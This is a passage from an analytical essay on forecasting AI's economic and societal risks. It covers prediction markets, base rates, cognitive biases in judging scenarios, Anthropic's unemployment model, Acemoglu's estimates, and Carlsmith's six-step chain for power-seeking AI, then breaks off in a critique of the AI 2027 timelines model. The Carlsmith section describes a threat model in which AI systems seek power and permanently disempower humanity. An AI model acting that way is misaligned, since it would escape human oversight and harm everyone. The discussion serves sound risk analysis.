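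Flight's remaining objection is that the memo has no model behind it. He remarks that economists can barely forecast employment two months ahead, yet people were inferring the future of work from a hypothetical story on Substack. This is a fair criticism of anyone who read the memo as a forecast, but it does not show that any step in the story is false. It also counts against confident reassurance, because if employment cannot be forecast two months ahead, nobody can be sure that it will hold up for more than two years. Much of Flight's own argument, at least as Lichtenberg reports it, is also common-sense projection. He reasons from the spread of earlier technologies, from Microsoft Office (which did not put office workers out of work) and from Keynes's mistaken prediction in 1930 of a 15-hour working week. If such reasoning is not evidence, most of his rebuttal is unsupported too.

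### What the traders were pricing

Kalshi is a US exchange where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Its contract on the "Citrini scenario" pays out if at least three of five things happen before July 2028. In March 2026 Kalshi reported that the price had risen from about 10 cents to 30, with more than $14 million traded. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, which lists the same contract on a cryptocurrency wallet's site, gives a price of 31%.

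None of the five conditions mentions AI. The table shows how two recent crises would have measured up against them, based on the fall in share prices from their peak.

| Condition | 2008–09 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment above 10% | No (peak of 10.0%) | Yes |
| S&P 500 down more than 30% | Yes | Yes |
| House prices down more than 10% in a year in New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago, Houston or Phoenix | Yes | No |
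| Workers' share of gross domestic income below 50% | No | No |
| Consumer prices lower than a year earlier | Yes | No |

The financial crisis of 2008–09 would have counted as a "Citrini scenario", although it had nothing to do with AI and unemployment never passed 10%. A small further decline in employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income would also meet one of the scenario's conditions without any crisis. That share has been only a little over 50% in recent years; the figure near 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use comes from a broader measure.

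The price may also be higher than the traders' probability. The contract pays out in a slump, when many people have lost money and an extra dollar is worth more to them, so some will buy it as insurance. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar is worth one and a half times as much to a trader in the slump as otherwise. She will then pay 30 cents for the contract when she thinks the probability is about 22%. Even 22% is high compared with the past, since no other episode after 1948 would clearly have met three of the conditions.

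Shares had not crashed by late 2026. In November, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) wrote in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that a Dow Jones index of one million would be 20 times its current value. The index, which tracks 30 large US companies, was therefore near 50,000, roughly where it began the year. But Kalshi's summary of the memo places the crash in 2027, so a believer in the memo would have expected markets to be about this calm in November 2026.

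### A base rate for the memo

The official monthly US unemployment rate has passed 10% in two episodes since 1948, and both reached the memo's 10.2%. The rate was at or above 10.2% from October 1982 to April 1983 and from April to July 2020. Counting months at exactly 10.0% adds a third episode, in October 2009.

June 2028 is 28 months after the memo's publication. The years from 1948 to 2025 contain 936 months, or about 33 windows of that length. Two episodes in 33 windows is 6%, and three is 9%. If a new window instead starts every month, so that the windows overlap, there are 909 windows, and 65 of them (about 7%) contain a month at 10.2% or above. The earlier figure of 5% was lower mainly because it used two-year blocks.

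So someone who knew nothing about AI might start with a probability of 6 to 9%. But the initial unemployment rate matters, and in the US it was a little over 4% at the beginning of 2026. It has risen from below 5% to 10.2% within 28 months only once, when a pandemic closed businesses in the spring of 2020. The recession of the early 1980s began with unemployment already above 7%. A forecaster who considers only periods with a similar initial rate therefore has just the 2020 rise as a precedent.

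Adding the fall in share prices removes even that one. These are the episodes since 1948 in which unemployment reached 10% or the S&P 500 fell by at least 38%:

| Episode | Peak unemployment | Fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–75 | 9.0% | 48% |
| 1980–83 | 10.8% | 27% |
| 2000–03 | 6.3% | 49% |
| 2007–09 | 10.0% | 57% |
| 2020 | 14.8% | 34% |

None of them meets both of the memo's figures. Relaxing the thresholds to 10% and 30% adds 2007–09 and 2020, so the count depends on minor differences in where the thresholds are set. Finding no cases also doesn't make the probability zero. If the true chance were 8% in each window, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no case in 33 windows. The record rules out a high base rate for the combination, but it can't distinguish 5% from 0.1%.

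### When a story should change the number

Bayes' rule gives the condition under which a causal story should move a forecaster away from the base rate. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the scenario is coming, divided by its probability if the scenario is not coming. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so a step in the story is evidence for the scenario only if it is more likely in a world heading for mass unemployment than in one that is not.

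A forecaster who starts at 6% has odds of 6 to 94. The likelihoods below are invented to show how the rule works, and each row starts again from 6%.

| Observation | Probability if 10.2% is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gets better at office tasks | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 6.5% |
| Shares are steady in November 2026 | 70% | 75% | 0.93 | 5.6% |
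| Postings for software engineers rise 11% | 25% | 50% | 0.5 | 3.1% |
| Many large firms cut their office staff by a fifth | 60% | 20% | 3 | 16% |

The memo's scenario depends on better AI, but observing better AI barely changes the forecast, because Flight expects it too. He and CitriniResearch disagree about how employers and consumers will respond, so observing what employers and consumers do changes the forecast most. A reader who sees the early, undisputed steps of a story come true may mistakenly feel that the whole story is being confirmed.

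The publication of a persuasive story is also, by itself, almost no evidence that the story will come true. Public interest in AI is so high that somebody would probably have written a vivid account of economic collapse whether or not a collapse was coming.

Reading the story can still be informative, because it may show the reader a path she had not considered. The textbook form of Bayes' rule doesn't cover this case, since it assumes she has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows. She has to revise her starting probability instead. Suppose her 6% covered only ordinary recessions. She now thinks there is a 10% chance that firms replace office workers quickly, and a 30% chance that this would push unemployment to 10.2%. The new path has a probability of 3%, and if it is independent of the ordinary causes, her total rises to almost 9%. Flight's objections apply to the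 30%. If his argument about demand convinces her, she might cut that figure to 10%, which would lower her total to about 7%.

Common-sense reasoning used in this way is evidence about particular steps, and other people can argue with it. It usually moves the forecast by a few percentage points. To get from 6% to 30%, where the Kalshi contract traded, a forecaster would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of almost 7.

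### Alexander, Pinker and a visible trend

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate about the danger from AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport and suggesting that bets should be about verifiable predictions. He also repeated his view that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous. One of his arguments is that the people who write them treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. Pinker regards any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

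Alexander replied that common sense is enough to see that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, even if philosophers find the word difficult, and that he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. He argued that unless someone can explain why progress should stop at a particular point, people should expect it to pass the human level eventually. He compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper that "proved" no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. A snake is longer than a person but not taller, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than both.

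Alexander also has statistical evidence that AI ability behaves somewhat like a single quantity. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores across a range of tests. One of Alexander's predictions also came true. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus noted that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, Pinker doubted it, and GPT-4 later solved problems of this kind. Pinker has acknowledged that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

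This result supports common-sense projection. A person without an equation extended a visible trend, and the trend continued, though a well-informed critic had expected otherwise. But the prediction was about what AI systems can do. It gives less support to claims about how society will respond, because there are fewer good trends to extend. Both sides of the dispute over the memo already accept Alexander's best-supported premise.

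Pinker objects more strongly to the later steps. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a comment in which he complains that people worried about AI begin with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". By Pinker's account, Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) reports that Pinker calls such odds "moods with decimal points". Yet Pinker also judges future dangers without a model. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and dismisses the machine that turns everyone into paperclips. That ranking seems sensible because common sense supports it.

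After Pinker's long reply in November, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* that he did not feel they had made progress. Pinker's earlier suggestion might help here. The argument about trophies ended because both men had committed to a test that a later model could pass or fail. To make similar progress on questions about society, they would need to find an event in the next year or two, perhaps in the job market, to which they assign clearly different probabilities.

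### Whose common sense, and which risks

Appealing to common sense is difficult partly because people's common sense differs. To address this, the philosopher Nick Beckstead recommends in *Common Sense as a Prior* (2013) starting from what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they were trying to be accurate and had seen the same evidence and arguments. He thinks a person with an unusual argument should depart from that starting point to the extent that the argument would persuade such people.

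This method gives the memo's scenario a fairly low probability. Economists, investors and business leaders are the obvious coalition, and many who read the memo closely were unconvinced. Their objections matter more than their mood, because Beckstead asks what they would think after hearing the arguments. If several of them had looked for a flaw in the spiral and failed to find one, a forecaster should have raised her estimate. The method's weakness is that she has to imagine how the coalition would respond to arguments most of its members have never considered, and she can easily imagine them agreeing with her.

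A related dispute concerns the word "speculative". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They contrast this with an asteroid on a partly measured path, where astronomers know that asteroids hit planets and the probability of a hit reflects imprecise measurements. The AI Futures Project objected to setting risks aside on this ground in its reply later that year, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

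The rules of probability support the objection. If there is a 50% chance that the memo's spiral is economically impossible, and a 10% chance of mass unemployment if it is possible, the overall chance of mass unemployment from this path is 5%. A minister who leaves speculative risks out of her plans is treating that 5% as 0. It may be reasonable to call a risk speculative when little is known about it, but that is a poor reason to assume the risk is small. However, Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has a method for producing numbers like the 50%, so the calculation works only for someone who accepts that judgement can supply them.

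### Why detail persuades

The case against common-sense projection rests largely on experiments showing that people misjudge how likely stories are. The best-known experiment used in this argument comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, a 1983 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it can only happen if the first does. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

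Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives the suspension a cause, so the longer description seems more plausible, although the added detail cannot make it more probable. The memo similarly adds a story about dismissed software engineers who cannot pay their mortgages to the bare statement "Unemployment reaches 10.2%". A reader who finds the whole memo more believable than its ending alone has made the same mistake as the analysts.

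Each added detail can make a scenario much less likely. Suppose that each of Kalshi's five conditions has a 30% chance and that they are independent. The chance that all five happen is about 0.2%, while the chance that at least three happen is 16%. In reality the conditions would tend to occur together, which narrows the gap, but the contract was still much more likely to pay out than the complete story was to happen. *AI 2027* can be misread in a similar way. Pinker notes that 2027 was only its authors' single most likely year when it was published, and that their median dates were later.

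Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, explained a wider set of such errors in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A against its alternative B is

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

A description of an event tends to gain support when it lists the ways the event could happen, even though the event is the same. Tversky and Koehler call this listing "unpacking". In one experiment, 120 Stanford students judged the causes of death of people who had died in the United States the previous year. Some judged a broad category and others its parts. The table gives the average estimates from students who judged the probability for a single person.

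| Category | Judged as a whole | Sum of three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% |

Accident, homicide and other unnatural causes together cover exactly the same deaths as "unnatural causes", but the students' estimates for the three parts added up to 21 points more than their estimate for the whole.

The same effect could raise forecasts of unemployment. In this example, again with invented numbers, a forecaster gives "mass unemployment" a support of 1 and "no mass unemployment" a support of 9, so the judged probability of mass unemployment is 10%. The forecaster then lists three routes to mass unemployment, each with a support of 0.8. Its total support becomes 2.4, and its judged probability rises to 2.4 / 11.4, or 21%, though nothing about the economy has changed. People who spend years writing scenarios of disruption repeatedly raise their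 own estimates in this way, while few people are paid to write equally detailed accounts of an economy that adjusts.

### Reference classes that disagree

A critic can add that common sense includes choosing comparisons, and that the obvious comparisons for AI contradict one another. Flight compares AI with the steam engine and the internet, and concludes that AI will raise incomes. Kedrosky uses the Engels' pause, from the same industrial revolution as the steam engine, to argue that workers may wait decades for a share of the gains. Both can be right about the history, since one comparison concerns total income and the other wages.

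Past predictions also support conflicting conclusions. Keynes expected machines to eliminate most work by now, and they have not. People who expected AI to stall at simple arithmetic were wrong in the other direction. A forecaster who groups the memo with "predictions that technology will end work" will give it a very low probability. She will give it a much higher one if she starts from how often "predictions that AI will soon stop improving" have failed.

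The long list of failed prophecies of doom is weak evidence against common-sense reasoning about society. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* describes a conference held in Vienna to mark Friday 13 November 2026, the day on which the scientist Heinz von Foerster predicted in 1960 that overpopulation would crush humanity. The day passed without incident. But a list of past predictions of extinction could never include a success, whereas a list of predicted slumps could. Von Foerster also based his prediction on a curve fitted to population figures, not on common sense, which might have led him to doubt that people would keep having children at that rate until overcrowding killed them.

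Despite these disagreements, each class of comparison can inform a particular step. The history of technology is evidence about how quickly firms adopt new tools, and past recessions are evidence about how unemployment spreads once spending falls. A forecaster can use both in one chain of steps without deciding what AI as a whole resembles. But the most important step, in which a machine becomes able to do most office work at once, has no close comparison.

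### Paths that people overlook

The experiments on detail also don't show which of the two estimates was wrong. The analysts in Istanbul were inconsistent as a group, but those who saw the longer description may have been more accurate. Those asked only about a suspension of relations may have underestimated its probability because they didn't think of an invasion of Poland, which the longer description mentioned.

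In Tversky and Koehler's figures, listing causes of death made one estimate more accurate and another less accurate. Natural causes account for more than 90% of deaths in the United States. Listing them raised the students' total from 58% to 73%, which was closer to the truth. Unnatural causes account for less than 10%, so raising that total from 32% to 53% increased the error.

People overlook causes that nobody lists for them. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be responsible. With the full diagram, people put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". The researchers then showed another group the diagram with several major causes removed. Judging by the first group's answers, the share under "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%,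 but it rose only to 14%.

The memo may therefore have improved the estimate of a minister who had never thought about mortgages held by well-paid office workers. She can guard against exaggeration by unpacking both sides. In the example with invented amounts of support, listing three routes to mass unemployment raised its judged probability from 10% to 21%. If she also lists what could prevent it, such as new jobs, cheaper services, lower interest rates and emergency spending, the support for "no mass unemployment" might double from 9 to 18. The probability then falls to 2.4 / 20.4, or about 12%.

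She should also notice whether each addition to a story is joined by "and" or "or". Each added event makes "firms dismiss staff *and* borrowers default *and* banks fail" less likely, while each added cause makes "unemployment rises because of AI, *or* a banking crisis, *or* another pandemic" more likely. Scenario writers mostly use "and", but the probability that a government needs usually depends on causes joined by "or".

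## What a quantitative model adds and what it leaves to judgement

In September 2026, seven months after CitriniResearch's memo, economists at the AI company Anthropic published a model that calculates a US unemployment rate for 2030 from assumptions about AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides American workers into two groups. The first group, 62% of workers, has management, professional, sales and office jobs, which the paper calls cognitive occupations. In the model, AI directly affects only this group. The second group includes electricians, cooks and lorry drivers.

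### From tasks to unemployment

The model treats the economy as a huge number of separate pieces of work, such as reviewing one contract. A firm gives each piece to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Three numbers determine how much AI raises productivity: the share of all tasks it can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and the gain each time. Two more determine how much work is left for people: the share of AI's work that it does without a person, and how many new human tasks appear for each task automated.

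If AI helps a person do a task faster, the task becomes cheaper and customers want more of it. The model assumes that half of the gain goes into doing more of the same task and the other half frees workers for something else.

A second part of the model calculates, month by month, how long those workers take to find new jobs. Firms in the model lay people off only because cognitive wages fall gradually to the level at which firms would employ everyone. Half of the gap between current wages and that level remains after a year. The unemployed look for work in both groups, but their search is less effective outside their own group. A formula gives the number of hires from the numbers of searchers and vacancies.

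Korinek and colleagues use US survey data to estimate how much less effective a job search is outside one's own group. Among unemployed people who found a job, 19% of cognitive workers and 11% of workers from the other group switched groups. As odds, these are 0.23 and 0.12. Multiplying the odds cancels out any difference in how fast the two groups hire, and the square root of the product is 0.17. In normal times, searching outside one's own group is therefore about one-sixth as effective as searching within it.

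The table gives the main assumptions and results for the three scenarios.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
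| Effectiveness of searching outside one's group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

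All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and even these involve judgement. A government survey found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. These firms use it for only some of their work, so Korinek and colleagues start the share of affected work done with AI at 10%. The values for 2030 are assumptions, and some are well outside past experience. For example, a search figure fitted only to managers and professionals, who find it hardest to leave cognitive work, would be about 0.09. The extreme scenario uses 0.04, on the reasoning that changing occupation is harder when many people try at once.

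### Three futures and no probabilities

Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. They want people who disagree about AI to be able to express their disagreement as different values for a few measurable quantities. They think that none of the three scenarios can be ruled out today, and that the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek told reporters that the next year or two will show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

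Unemployment passes 10% in one of the three scenarios, but reading that as a probability of one-third would again apply the principle of indifference. People who discuss the model have opinions about which scenario is more likely, but those opinions don't come from the model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the technology to improve very fast but to spread more slowly than people think, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who read a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

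Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and converted their answers into inputs for the model. One question asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. By 2030, 52% expected it to be able to run a small online business with no employees, and 39% expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery, though 40% said it never would. Other questions covered how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation.

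For the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%. This is close to the substantial scenario, partly because Korinek and colleagues used that scenario's values for new human tasks and the speed of hiring, which the survey did not ask about.

About 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic. This figure measures how common those views were among respondents, and it could be 10% whether the scenario's probability was 1% or 50%. Few respondents are likely to have thought about how often firms will use AI in 2030, and the model cannot make their answers better informed.

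Anthropic's public page gives the typical respondent's GDP gain as 10%, while the paper gives 8.6%. The difference seems to come from the order of the calculation. The paper runs each person's answers through the model and takes the median result, whereas entering the median answer to each question into the published equations gives roughly 10%. Anyone who combines several experts' inputs into one forecast has to make the same choice, which can change the forecast even when the inputs stay the same.

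### An interested publisher and a missing mechanism

Anthropic sells the technology that the model describes. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* argues that forecasts like the extreme scenario encourage investment in AI. It says that the paper came out two months before Anthropic offered shares to the public, and that the company's filing implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based largely on the pay of knowledge workers worldwide. Before the paper appeared, Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, had already mentioned critics who accused the company of using AI safety to consolidate power and raise its valuation.

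Anthropic's interest in the results is a good reason to check the assumptions, and the published equations make that possible. If that interest influenced the results, it most likely did so through the 2030 values for what AI can do, how much people use it and how much it helps. A sceptic can lower all three in the company's online tool and see how unemployment changes, but will find it harder to notice what the model leaves out.

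The model omits the spiral in CitriniResearch's memo, in which job losses reduce spending and so cause further job losses. It also has no recessions or financial crises, so it cannot be used to settle the argument between CitriniResearch and Frank Flight about demand. Its 11.9% unemployment arises in a booming economy where dismissed office workers struggle to move into other occupations. The paper therefore does not confirm the memo, even though both contain double-digit unemployment.

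Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, told Truthdig that rapid growth with so many people out of work is impossible, because nobody would buy the additional output. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is 0.5% higher than it would be without AI, since higher pay outside offices makes up for the losses inside them. Income from capital is 81% higher, so almost all of the additional demand would have to come from owners of capital. Storm is right that the model assumes they would supply it. But his claim that such growth is impossible depends on owners being unable or unwilling to do so, and that claim about their behaviour needs its own evidence.

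Storm also says that the productivity growth in the extreme scenario has never happened and can be safely discarded. The lack of a precedent justifies a low probability but not a zero probability, as with the memo's combined crash.

### The same AI with different wages

A model is particularly useful for finding out which assumptions matter. For example, Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with the same AI but varied how quickly wages adjust.

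| Share of the wage gap left after a year | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |

A forecast that unemployment will pass 10% by 2030 is right in three columns and wrong in the first, although AI has the same abilities in all four. Korinek and colleagues chose 50% for this number but say there is no agreed value. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which suggests a figure near 90%. But people who lose a job and find another often accept much lower pay, which suggests a figure closer to zero.

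Someone thinking only about software engineers and mortgages could easily have missed this. In the first column, office workers' pay would be 42% lower than it would otherwise have been, yet the official unemployment rate would look excellent, so a minister who planned to act when unemployment reached 8% would never do so.

Another assumption is how readily investors supply more capital, such as data centres and other equipment, when the return on it rises. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 30% higher than without AI if capital is unlimited at the usual return, and 9% lower if it is scarce. Korinek and colleagues assume a fairly plentiful supply because investors around the world finance computing equipment and firms can install it within a year or two.

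The model also allows AI to speed up research, but the effect is tiny. In the extreme scenario, a larger economy spends about 32% more on research, which would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%. Because this takes decades, the stock is only 0.6% higher by 2030. New ideas in the model don't improve AI itself, whereas in *AI 2027*, AI that improves AI drives everything else. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce such an acceleration and that their estimate is probably a lower bound. The 0.6% is therefore not evidence against *AI 2027*, because the model leaves out the central mechanism of that story.

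### Acemoglu's small gain and his worst case

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, reached a much lower estimate with a similar kind of model. He circulated it in 2024, and it appeared the following year in a journal. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a result called Hulten's theorem, by which the effect on the whole economy depends on two things:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

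For the first number, Acemoglu combined an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks with another that using it would be worthwhile for 23% of those, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. He multiplied this by an average saving of about 14.4% to get 0.66% over ten years.

The same multiplication gives results close to those of the much larger Anthropic model. For that model, the saving is labour's 60% share of income multiplied by the logarithmic gain where people use AI.

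| | Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Modest scenario, by 2030 | 4% | 18% | 0.7% |
| Substantial scenario, by 2030 | 12% | 27% | 3.2% |
| Extreme scenario, by 2030 | 30% | 48% | 14.4% |

The full model gives gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% for the three scenarios. The gain in the extreme scenario is about 22 times Acemoglu's because AI is applied to 6.5 times as many tasks and saves 3.3 times as much on each. The models' equations explain almost none of the difference. To choose between the two forecasts, a reader has to judge how much office work AI will do by 2030 and how much it will save, since neither model estimates these amounts.

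Comparisons between models can mislead when they mix different time periods or measures. Korinek and colleagues describe the GDP gain in their modest scenario as only slightly higher than Acemoglu's estimate, while Storm says the scenario assumes about seven times as much productivity growth as Acemoglu forecasts. Korinek and colleagues compare total gains, ignoring that Acemoglu's takes ten years. Storm compares yearly rates, but he appears to use output per worker for the scenario and a narrower measure for Acemoglu's forecast. Output per worker also rises when workers get more equipment. On the narrower measure, the modest scenario produces about the same total gain in four years as Acemoglu expects in ten, so its yearly growth is roughly two and a half times as fast.

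*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but omits the most important ones. The post also questions some of his estimates of the effects he does count. The first objection is harder to answer, because someone would have to add the missing effects to the model instead of just changing a number.

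In autumn 2026 Acemoglu was much more pessimistic, telling the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that US unemployment could triple within a decade in the worst case, if policymakers and businesses do nothing, as NDTV Profit reports. That would raise it from a little over 4% to about 13%, slightly above Anthropic's extreme scenario. The NDTV Profit article mentions no probability and no model behind the figure. Acemoglu was concerned about speed, because the first phase of the Industrial Revolution took about 80 years and AI is affecting many sectors at once.

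His warning is consistent with his earlier estimate. In work with the economist Pascual Restrepo, he has described "so-so" technologies, which replace workers while saving very little money. Suppose a firm replaces a $50,000 clerk with software costing $48,000. The clerk loses $50,000 and the economy gains $2,000. Enough cases like this could cause serious unemployment while barely raising productivity.

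The Anthropic model can produce something similar. Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and job search, and made capital scarce. GDP rose by 7.2%, but workers' total income fell by 4.3% of GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the economic gain. None of the three main scenarios shows this result, although every input lies within the ranges the paper considers, so a reader who treats the modest and extreme scenarios as the two ends of a scale would miss it.

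### Multiplying six steps

The best-known small model of AI risk is Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It multiplies the probabilities of six steps to estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and seek power. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Estimate | Product so far |
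|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

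The fourth row, the most relevant to social disruption, implies a probability of about 14% that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage. That is nearly three times the final figure of 5% that people usually quote. Someone who gave only the final figure could not have given a finance minister the 14%.

Small changes in the estimates change the answer a great deal. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points brings it to 12%, and lowering each by ten brings it to 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether the third step's probability is 40% or 50%, so the calculation supports a range of roughly 2% to 12% much better than it supports 5.1%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

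People who use the same structure can still reach very different probabilities. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation for which Carlsmith wrote the report, asked philosophers and forecasters to review it. They used broadly the same steps, but their overall probabilities ranged from about 0.00002% to more than 77%. The steps did help them identify where they disagreed, which the overall probabilities alone can hide. Two reviewers might both say 3%, even though one doubts that anyone will build such systems soon and the other expects them soon but thinks they will be easy to control.

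*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* rebuilt the chain of steps in software. A user can enter a spread of values for each step instead of a single figure, choose whose estimates to use, and see which step contributes most to the uncertainty. This makes the disagreement easier to examine, but every estimate is still somebody's opinion.

A chain covers only the path its author wrote down. Carlsmith's excludes people who use AI deliberately to seize power, wars that AI makes more likely, and the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If his 5% were right and all other paths together added 4%, the total risk from AI would be close to 9%. Similarly, a model of unemployment that counted only office layoffs would miss the effects of a crash in AI shares. Omitting paths makes the answer too low, while an exaggerated estimate at any step makes it too high, and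 the arithmetic cannot show which error is larger.

It is also hard to estimate the probability of a later step while assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith's fifth estimate is about a world in which companies have already released unsafe systems and failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Governments in that world are probably less competent than average, or the systems are harder to stop. Someone who imagines today's governments responding to a sudden emergency will estimate too low a probability.

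### Steps that share a cause

A Bayesian network deals with dependence more explicitly. It is a diagram of events with arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each event giving its probability under every combination of its causes. In an example with invented numbers, firms have a 30% chance of adopting AI quickly. If they do, the probability of mass dismissals is 60% and that of large losses at banks is 50%. If they do not, each has a probability of 10%. Apart from their shared dependence on adoption, the dismissals and the bank losses are unrelated.

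Overall, dismissals then have a probability of 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%, and bank losses 22%. Multiplying these gives 5.5% for both, which is wrong because quick adoption makes both more likely. The network calculates the two cases separately:

0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.097

The probability of both is therefore almost 10%. A network can also be updated with each new observation. If mass dismissals occur, the probability that adoption has been quick rises from 30% to 72%, and the probability of bank losses rises from 22% to about 39%. Regulators who accept the tables could use these figures to judge how much a wave of dismissals should worry them about banks.

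Filling in the tables is the hard part. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers led by the non-profit SaferAI built nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks, dividing each attack into steps. Experts, and AI systems playing the part of experts, estimated how an AI's score on tests of hacking skill would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The researchers then combined the estimates by simulation.

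This brings measurements of AI into the calculation, unlike the unemployment chain in the first section. But the step from a test score to successful attacks on real companies is still a judgement. Cyber attacks are also well suited to modelling, because they happen every day and security firms record them. For mass unemployment, the equivalent step would go from a score on office tasks to the number of people firms dismiss, and nobody has yet seen AI cause dismissals on a large scale.

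### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027* was accompanied by a model of when AI would be able to replace the best human programmers. In June 2025, titotal published a long critique of the model. One of the main criticisms concerned the shape of its curve for the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version of the model, each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before.

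That small-looking assumption has a dramatic effect. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, the one after that about four, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

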